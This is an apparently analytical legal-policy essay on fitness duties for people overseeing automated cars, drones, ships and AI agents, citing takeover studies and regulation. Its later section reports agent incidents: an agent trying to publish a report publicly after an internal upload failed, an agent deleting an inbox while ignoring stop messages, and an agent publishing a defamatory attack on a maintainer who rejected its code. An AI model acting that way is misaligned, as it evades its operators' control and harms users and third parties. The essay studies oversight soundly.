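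In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with failed lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests had caused a backlog and that the delayed answers had added to congestion. There were too few remote staff for the number of requests, even if all of them were sober and alert.

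Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available vehicles if the staff cannot keep up. A regulator could require every company to do the same, and to show how quickly its staff would answer during a power cut or a flood. That would be better than a fixed limit on vehicles per assistant, because an assistant can handle more vehicles on a quiet night than in an emergency. Regulators would first need the figures that the companies are keeping secret.

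### Drones and ships

American drone law applies the same alcohol rules to people with different powers. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds, a remote pilot may not fly within eight hours of drinking alcohol, while under its influence or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 per cent or more. These rules also apply to anyone else who handles the controls and to a visual observer, who watches the drone and warns the pilot of hazards.

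A visual observer has no controls and can only give advice, so the rule shows that a legislature can require advisers to be sober without treating them as pilots. But an observer may have to give a warning within a second or two, whereas a robotaxi can usually wait for its assistant. The case for an eight-hour ban on drinking is therefore weaker for assistants than for observers, but the case for requiring assistants to be sober at work is no weaker.

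Part 107 also bars a person from piloting more than one drone at once without a waiver. This rule suits someone watching a single drone in the sky but not a delivery company with a hundred automated ones. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a new Part 108 for drones that fly beyond anyone's line of sight. The proposal replaced the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator, who oversees flights and can intervene, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation. It also moved much of the responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company. As with robotaxis, greater automation makes the company's organisation more important than before and any one person's flying less so.

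The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Its working group agreed that every autonomous ship should still have a human master who is responsible for it, however much the ship does by itself. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The organization planned to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

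This principle prevents a shipping company from saying that nobody was in charge, but it could make the master take the blame for failures he could not prevent. It also exposes a gap in the fitness rules. The main international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping sets an alcohol limit and minimum hours of rest, but only for seafarers serving on board. A master on shore could have the same responsibility as one on the bridge without having to follow the same rules. The simplest solution would be to apply those rules to anyone who serves as master, wherever he works.

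### The rules compared

| Regime | Who holds the power | Fitness rules for the individual | Readiness rules for the company | Who is punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, remote driving | Remote driver | Licence and drink-driving law | Not yet settled | Driver, for her own driving |
| Britain, journeys with no user-in-charge | Licensed operator and its staff | Not yet settled for assistants | Must detect and respond to problems | Operator, or anyone who uses a vehicle without oversight |
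| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Licence, health, training, rest and drink-driving law | Enough qualified drivers and limits on delay | Driver; keeper may lose its approval |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Technical supervisor | Qualifications, but probably not drink-driving law | Keeper must ensure supervision | Supervisor, if she negligently injures someone; keeper may lose its approval |
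| California | Remote driver or assistant | Licensing and training; drunk-driving law probably covers only drivers | 30 seconds to answer emergency services | Mainly the manufacturer |
| US drones, Part 107 | Remote pilot, advised by any observer | Eight hours without alcohol and a 0.04 limit | None comparable | Mainly the pilot |
| Autonomous ships, international principles | Master, on board or on shore | Seafarers' limits apply on board | Master must have the means to intervene | Depends on national law |

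## How well people can intervene

A law can require someone to take over from a machine even if they are unable to. Researchers have measured how quickly people respond when a car alerts them to take over, how well they drive afterwards, and how much alcohol, tiredness and boredom affect them. Most of this work uses driving simulators, which are safer than real roads but less realistic. The results suggest that most sober people can respond within the ten seconds that international rules require. A few cannot, and some who respond in time still crash.

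### How long people take to respond

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers from conditional automation. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. They cite a 2019 analysis in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, and older drivers were no slower.

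Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a ten-second transition period may be too short for some drivers even though the average is under three seconds. In the best-known example, reported by Claims Journal (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and were slower when distracted. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Nothing urgent was happening, so the slowest drivers may have been careful. Even so, a legislature that based a transition period on the average would be ignoring slow drivers, who are the most likely to end up in court.

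The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study designed with the British rules in mind. The researchers analysed 87 drivers, who each made eight short trips. The drivers had nothing to do on two of the trips, and on the others they read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, watched a film, played Tetris on a phone, or moved cotton balls into a cup to imitate eating popcorn. After two to four minutes the car prompted them to take over, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

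The drivers had up to 30 seconds to respond and did not know about the ten-second rule. Many responded quickly, but some took more than ten seconds, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver. Drivers using phones often took over quickly because they had not put the phone task aside, and some continued it while driving. Few drivers checked their mirrors. A legal test based only on response speed would favour a driver who grabs the wheel with a game still running over one who first puts down a magazine and looks around.

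Simulators may exaggerate the delay. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each manufacturer's average delay was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers who were watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly somebody absorbed in a film would take over.

Giving people more time helps because they do not use all of it to take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers who had five seconds took over in 2.05 seconds on average, while drivers who had ten took 2.60. The second group used only about half a second of the extra five to take over, and had the rest to work out what to do. However, drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms.

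### Responding in time and still crashing

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave 113 licensed drivers a much harder test. Each driver read from a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 kilometres an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the car signalled the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and one soon entered the driver's blind spot.

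Fifty of the 113 drivers hit something, usually the first of the faster cars. The researchers had chosen the scenario because it had divided drivers in an earlier study, so the crash rate cannot be applied to ordinary motorways. The drivers were sober and drove regularly, so a duty to be fit would not have prevented their crashes. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. Drivers who braked could avoid a collision in the eight seconds they had, but those who tried to change lanes often could not.

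The drivers who succeeded tended to have better spatial memory, to be better at tracking a moving target with a mouse, and to drive more miles each year. A licensing authority could require practice, but punishing somebody for poor spatial memory would be harsh.

### What is left of 300 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles an hour, when it signals its user to take over. Roadworks block the lane 300 metres ahead. The car holds its speed for the ten-second transition period. The user then brakes firmly, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, and needs another 75 metres to stop.

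| User responds after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 120 metres | 180 metres | Stops with 105 metres to spare |
| 8 seconds | 240 metres | 60 metres | Hits the roadworks at about 30 miles an hour |
| 12 seconds | 360 metres | None | Has already hit them at full speed |

The user who takes eight seconds to take over meets the deadline but still crashes. Under the British Act he would become the driver at the eighth second, so a prosecutor could examine his driving in the almost three seconds before the crash. Section 47(3) should help him if the car caused the problem by issuing the takeover request too late and he then drove as well as could reasonably be expected.

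The car in this example is badly designed because it leaves no room to stop if nobody responds. If it braked more gently, at 4 metres per second every second, it would need about 113 metres to stop after the transition period ended, so it would have to detect the roadworks and issue its demand more than 400 metres away. The user who takes eight seconds could then stop comfortably, and the car would already be braking when the one who takes twelve responded.

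Even a user who responds after four seconds may not be fully aware of what is happening on the road. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds, longer than the whole transition period, before they were watching the road ahead as much as in normal driving.

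### Alcohol

There is little research on drunk people taking over from automated cars. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 experiments and counted only two as concerning automated driving. Only one of those tested takeovers. The review's search ended in September 2021, so it would have missed later studies.

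*Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulator experiment that compared 36 drivers' performance after a placebo and at blood alcohol levels of 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. The drivers did a simple task that kept their attention off the road until the car signalled them to take over, in seven situations such as a pedestrian crossing. At 0.08 per cent, they took longer to respond and had worse control of the car's speed and position. At 0.05 per cent, they did slightly worse on fewer measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

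The drink-drive limit in England is equivalent to 0.08 per cent, so a user-in-charge could be measurably worse at taking over while still within the limit. The evidence for a lower limit is weaker, at least for takeovers. None of the volunteers was nearly as drunk as Peter Sheldrake, who had about four times the English limit in his breath and would probably have done much worse.

Dong and colleagues report similar effects in ordinary driving. Drivers react more slowly as their blood alcohol rises, and drunk drivers brake later and then press the pedal harder. Some also steer too sharply when they meet a hazard. A drunk user may therefore respond late to a real demand and then overreact.

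These experiments do not measure how often drunk people take over when they should leave the car alone. Wiedemann's drivers took over because the car prompted them to. To measure needless interventions, researchers would have to put drunk volunteers on a long, uneventful journey with working controls and count how often they interfered. That frequency matters a good deal for Level 4 cars with steering wheels, where the main danger from a drunk occupant is wrongful use of the controls.

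### Fatigue, sleep and waking

Fatigue, unlike intoxication, can set in simply from sitting in an automated car. *Mental States and Machine* (Lo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Oliver Jarosch and colleagues with 73 participants. Those who took over after a long period of automated driving reacted more slowly, and had other problems, compared with those who took over after a short one. A rule based only on whether someone was rested at the start of the trip will miss this kind of fatigue.

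Sleep is a harder case, since being able to nap is one of the attractions of a self-driving car. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports a simulator experiment that gave people unusually good conditions for waking up. The seat reclined to 45 degrees during the automated drive, and a voice told participants whether they were allowed to sleep. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat, displayed a message, spoke to them and sounded a tone every five seconds. They had 30 seconds before the car stopped, three times the minimum under UN Regulation 157.

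The experiment concerned sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel just after waking. A car alarm that wakes a driver in time may satisfy a rule about perceiving a transition demand, but sleep inertia may still make his first half-minute at the wheel dangerous.

No test for sleepiness is as simple and widely accepted as the breath test for alcohol. An employer can limit shifts and require breaks, as May Mobility does for its remote assistants, but no one sets such limits for a private motorist. A camera that detects when his eyes close would be more useful than a law requiring him to get enough sleep. The car could then wake him before he had to take over, or leave the motorway while traffic was light.

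### Attention during long supervision

With driver assistance, people have to keep watching the road while doing very little. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) compared supervising a self-driving car with driving manually, in participants who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. When they supervised, they felt sleepier, drifted off involuntarily more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention.

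The participants had not broken any plausible fitness rule. They were about as tired as people normally are, and driving had been helping to keep them awake. The driver who said he had been asleep when he hit a patrol car at Fairfield in October was not drunk either. The law can still blame a supervisor who starts a long journey exhausted, or who feels himself nodding off and carries on. Blaming him is less fair when many well-behaved people would have had the same lapse in his place.

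Some recent studies are more encouraging. Bazilinskyy and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors ride through real traffic jams in what looked like a Level 3 car but was driven by a hidden human. The researchers told the assessors that they did not need to watch the road, but most kept watching it and tried to predict when they would have to take over. However, the assessors were experts on short trips, and they were describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher sitting beside them, which must have made it harder to stop paying attention.

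In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary trips with driver assistance. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was not just turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light. Of the drivers who braked or steered, 65.6 per cent began before the system switched off. Many supervisors evidently notice that something is wrong and act on it.

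But the recordings include only takeovers. They would omit a driver who slept through a hazard and was lucky, so they show how attentive drivers intervene but can't be used to estimate how many drivers pay attention. They also show that an intervention takes time to work. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the cars came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A court should therefore not infer that a driver did nothing merely because the gap kept shrinking.

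Better evidence about Level 3 cars on real roads may be slow to arrive. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some manufacturers have paused sales of Level 3 systems because of weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

### Remote operators

A remote driver has all of these problems and others. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study with full-size vehicles, lists delay, a narrow view, and the loss of the forces and sounds that a person in the car would notice. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of control screens for remote operators, adds that remote drivers find it hard to judge speed, acceleration and depth. A sober remote driver may therefore misjudge a gap that would be obvious from the driver's seat.

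*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested people steering a small experimental vehicle over a real wireless network. Their commands took about 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle and the return signal took about 0.3, for a total delay of 0.4 seconds. That is twice the limit in Germany's regulation on remote driving. Under the German formula, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have to slow to 25. The researchers also tested commands that took up to half a second to arrive. At half a second, with the same return delay, the vehicle would have to slow to 12.5 kilometres an hour.

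*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote driving tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A remote driver can learn to allow for a constant delay by turning the wheel slightly early, but she cannot prepare for a delay that triples halfway round a bend. A regulator should therefore limit both the length of the delay and how much it varies.

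*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the vehicle. It looked for harsh driving events that might lead the safety driver to intervene, and recommended training aimed at the remote drivers' particular weaknesses. Such training seems worthwhile because an ordinary licence only shows that someone can drive when they can feel the car. However, training will not remove the delay between the remote driver and the vehicle. *Guiding, not Driving* expects this delay to remain a serious bottleneck for the foreseeable future and favours giving the vehicle commands over steering it remotely.

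A remote assistant who advises the vehicle does not have to cope with a communication delay while steering, and the vehicle can usually wait while the assistant makes sense of an unfamiliar street. These are good reasons to design remote work around advice wherever possible, and to expect much less of a person who has to take the controls suddenly.

### The moral crumple zone

If even fit people often fail, a law that punishes failure may punish whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of an Air France airliner, and named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human operator absorbs the blame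 and the technology is protected. Elish argues that people may hold an operator responsible for what a system did even though the operator had limited control over it.

Experiments can show that people sometimes have very little control over an autonomous system, though not whether prosecutors and newspapers blame the wrong people. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one car warned the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. People need an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so a driver who relied on the warning had no real chance. Blaming that driver for responding late would be a clear example of what Elish describes.

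The driver might still be at fault for relying on the warning. If the car had only driver assistance, he was supposed to watch the lane markings himself. The same is true of Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, although her case fits Elish's argument in another way, because Arizona charged her and not the company.

The claim is least convincing when the person was drunk. Alcohol measurably affects takeovers, and people can generally decide whether to drink before a journey. So even if a drunk user had little control in the last few seconds before a crash, it is fair to punish him at least for being drunk.

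One way to decide whether a failure to take over deserves blame is to ask how many sober, rested and trained people would have succeeded in the same situation. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, 56 per cent did. Because almost half of these competent drivers failed, a driver's failure in that situation is poor evidence of carelessness. If 99 per cent had succeeded, a driver who failed would need to explain why. A manufacturer could run such tests before selling a car and give the results to the regulator, so that courts would not have to guess how many people would have succeeded.

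### Matching duties to abilities

The law can avoid creating what Elish calls moral crumple zones if it asks people only for what a fit person can do. But a designer decides much of what a fit person can do. If a designer halves the warning time its cars give, fewer people can respond in time, and a rule that only excused the users would leave nobody responsible for the extra crashes. The designer therefore needs its own duty to leave enough time and to make the car safe when nobody responds.

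Liang and colleagues suggest that a designer might set that time by having the car predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current traffic, then add a buffer for dealing with the hazard. In the experiments for which they could calculate the recommended time, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time left a further 6 seconds. In one study, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions down to the study's target rate. On these figures, ten seconds is enough for the average driver, but a driver who takes eight seconds to take over needs at least twelve.

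A car that predicts its driver's response has to monitor him, and some people will dislike having a camera that could later provide evidence against them. That objection is reasonable, but the same camera could also help a driver accused of reacting too slowly, by showing that he was awake and did his best.

The case for a duty to be sober is fairly strong. Alcohol at the English drink-drive limit makes takeovers worse, a person can usually avoid it, and the police can test for it. A duty to respond to a clear demand is reasonable, provided that the time allowed is long enough for slow responders and the car can stop safely without them. A duty to be rested also has support, but it works best where an employer controls working hours.

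A duty to watch a reliable machine for hours and step in unprompted has much less support. People can do this for a while, and some do it well, but the longer they watch, the harder it is to stay attentive. Convicting the occasional supervisor who dozes off will not keep the others awake. Where a machine needs constant supervision, a legislature would do better to limit how long each person supervises, or to require the machine to check that somebody is still paying attention.

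## What agent operators can stop and what the law asks of them

An AI agent can take dozens of actions in the ten seconds that a self-driving car gives its user to respond. But the agent's operator may have more ways to intervene than a driver. She may be able to refuse a single action, interrupt the agent's work, withdraw its access to an account or shut down the computer it runs on. The effect of each control depends on who holds it and on what the agent has already done.

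### The controls and who holds them

The bookkeeper's invoice agent involves at least three parties. A developer supplies the AI model, her employer sets up the agent and gives it access to the firm's accounts, and she starts it and deals with its questions.

The bookkeeper may approve individual payments, but her employer decides which payments need approval. Refusing a payment stops only that payment, and the agent may then try to complete its task another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

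Interrupting an agent ends its current run, but not necessarily the programs it has started. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to end a background program by asking the agent to run a separate command. This is a problem if they are stopping the agent because it ignores instructions. Some agents also have scheduled tasks that start them again later.

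The employer or the bank can withdraw an agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account. This works even if the agent ignores every message, because the bank then rejects the agent's requests. But the agent can still use its other accounts, and the bank may complete payments it has already accepted.

The host is the computer the agent runs on, and whoever operates it can shut it down. That might be the bookkeeper if the computer is on her desk, or otherwise her employer or a cloud company. A shutdown stops everything on the machine, but it may leave work half finished and destroy the record of what the agent did.

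The developer can stop supplying the model, but it may know little about what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company cannot reliably tell which requests from a business customer's software belong to the same task. An agent could therefore use the company's model to make a payment without the company knowing whether anybody had approved it. A developer also cannot cut off a model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

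| Control | Who usually holds it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | User, within limits the company sets | The agent can try another way |
| Interrupt the run | User, and sometimes the company | Background programs and scheduled tasks |
| Withdraw credentials | Account owner or company administrator | Other accounts, and requests already accepted |
| Shut down the host | Whoever runs the computer | Half-finished work and missing records |
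| Cut off the model | Developer | Programs already running, or a switch to another model |

None of these controls recalls an email or reverses a payment. After stopping the agent, the bookkeeper might have to phone the bank and write to a supplier, so a duty only to press stop would require too little. Similarly, the squatter in *R v Miller* had a duty to deal with the fire he had started.

### How people use the controls

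Anthropic's February 2026 study examined Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

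Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many of them were watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Most of these users were probably improving the work rather than preventing harm.

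Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. If drivers become drowsy while supervising a car, few people are likely to watch a screen closely for 45 minutes.

An agent can also stop and ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are like transition demands without a deadline, since the work is only delayed if the user is away. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and a user who waits to be asked will miss the mistakes the agent does not detect.

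The study also sampled nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending an email. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls from limited information. People were involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

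An operator's involvement may amount to little more than clicking a button. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Some users avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. Others turn the prompts off, and by August 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with them off.

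Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts they did see. Most of the commands were probably safe, so approving them was not necessarily careless. But the company also tested whether people would refuse a plainly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to approve a dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

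Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode, which it made the default for many users that month. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. Fatigue explains only part of it, because five out of six people approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Requiring approvers to be rested would not have helped most of them.

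The automated check missed only six of the commands that people refused. If people and the check had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. People may add more when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, although many may have just wanted a different approach.

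### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks when she tried it on her real one in February 2026. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens its record of the conversation to make room. The shortened record omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email.

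Yue was watching from her phone. At 6.00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03, but the agent continued. She then ran to the Mac mini computer hosting it. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she said she could not stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host".

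Her messages apparently failed because OpenClaw treated only certain phrases as stop commands and passed anything else to the model as conversation. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reproduces a reply telling her that the single word "stop" would have worked. The magazine wondered whether the story was real, since it seemed strange that she had not tried the word on its own, but someone watching her email disappear may well type a full sentence.

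OpenClaw's developers soon made the stop command accept more wordings. Version 2026.2.24 added the phrases "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" and allowed exclamation marks, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all of Yue's orders would now work if she sent each as a separate message.

Yue was probably the only person who knew what was happening in time to stop it. She could have prevented the deletions by giving the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, a restriction that would have survived compaction. She called her error a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had made her overconfident. Once the deletions began, she might also have used her phone to withdraw the agent's access to her email account, although finding the right setting could have taken longer than running to the computer.

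Nothing suggests that Yue was unfit, and she was ready, since she noticed the problem and responded within minutes. She also knew far more about AI than most users. But the control she had with her worked only if she knew the right words. A court applying *Webster* might struggle to decide whether she had a real opportunity to intervene before she reached the Mac mini.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

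In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh (2026) describes how an agent attacked him after he rejected its work that same month. He helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun had proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib's code. According to Willison, the proposal was clearly AI-generated and Shambaugh closed it. The agent then posted a link to a blog entry of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

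The agent's activity records show that it published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. He later put the odds at 75 per cent that it wrote the attack without direction or approval, 20 per cent that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent.

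The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator had not read the attack before it appeared, and had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words "with min supervision". When the agent reported someone else's comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". An operator who replies this way gives up one of the best chances to intervene. The agent's configuration file also included the instruction "Don't stand down".

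If this account is true, the operator could have stopped the attack by requiring approval for blog posts. After publication, the operator could have taken the post down and shut off the agent, but instead told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The operator did not know about the attack beforehand because they had chosen not to supervise the agent, and Shambaugh suspects they delayed the shutdown out of curiosity about the experiment.

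Others had less power to intervene. Shambaugh could reply in public, but he did not know whom to ask to stop the agent. GitHub, the site where the agent was submitting code, could have suspended its account. The operator had switched between models from several developers, so no single developer saw everything the agent was doing. If one of them had blocked the agent, it would have stopped only until the operator switched models again.

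The operator finally deleted the agent's virtual machine and rented server. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) quotes a notice that the deletion had left the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable". It stopped the agent, but probably also destroyed the best evidence of what the operator had told it to do. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that a public record would survive.

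### The European Union's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a fitness duty for people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that works only for people who know a secret word is unlikely to satisfy this requirement.

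Article 26 applies to deployers, which are usually the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people the necessary support, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. Authority matters because a well-trained clerk who needs her manager's permission to stop the system is little use when the manager can't be reached.

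Neither article mentions sobriety or rest, or specifies how quickly an overseer must respond. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it does not set a maximum shift length or limit how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator might still decide that someone who was regularly drunk at work lacked the necessary competence, but that would extend the word beyond its usual meaning.

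A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A second person helps only if both are paying attention. Two independent reviewers who each performed like Anthropic's testers would together have stopped only about 25 per cent of the dangerous commands. Checking a face is a different task, however, so the rate may not be the same.

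These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a more general duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI, known as AI literacy.

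A regulator will be able to fine a company that assigns oversight to an untrained person, but the Act does not make it an offence for the overseer to be unfit. An individual can sometimes be a deployer. For example, a self-employed recruiter who uses AI to rank candidates would have to make sure the overseer was competent, even if she was the overseer herself. The deployer's duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as tidying their inboxes.

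### Negligence and California's AB 316

Negligence law applies to individuals as well as companies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. The person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless and caused their loss. Courts judge a drunk person by the standard of a sober one, so an operator who misses an alarm because she is drunk cannot use that as an excuse. But she is not liable in negligence merely for being drunk, or for a loss that a sober person could not have prevented. When an employee is careless at work, her employer is usually liable as well.

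Leaving an agent free to publish for 59 hours without reading what it writes looks careless. In February 2026, the operator could have argued that nobody would expect a bug-fixing program to attack a maintainer. That argument is weaker now that the case is well known. Shambaugh would more naturally sue for defamation, because the main harm was to his reputation, but he would first have to identify the operator. He has called for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners.

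Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Florida driver who blamed his Cybertruck made much the same argument, but in a criminal case, which AB 316 does not cover.

Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly to blame. These defences matter for a user with little real control, who might otherwise take the blame for a badly designed agent. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the attack. Not knowing why would not in itself be a defence in a Californian court, but it might support an argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

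AB 316 applies to individuals and organisations alike, but it does not require anyone to be sober, trained or available.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what each agent can do and which systems it can reach. It also advises them to divide responsibility clearly among developers, deployers and users, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

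The framework recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly checking whether their oversight works. The checks are particularly useful because a company that only counts approvals cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything without reading it. It could tell them apart by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers.

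The framework is voluntary and its advice is mainly for organisations, so an overseer who ignores it commits no offence. A court could still use it as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

### The bookkeeper's lunch

None of these laws requires the bookkeeper herself to be sober or reachable while her invoice agent is running. If she drinks too much at lunch and every invoice is genuine, her employer may discipline her, but she has committed no offence. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would probably not cover the agent even after December 2027, because paying invoices is not one of the listed high-risk uses. An EU employer's AI literacy duty would apply, but training her in AI would not ensure that she is sober while the agent is running.

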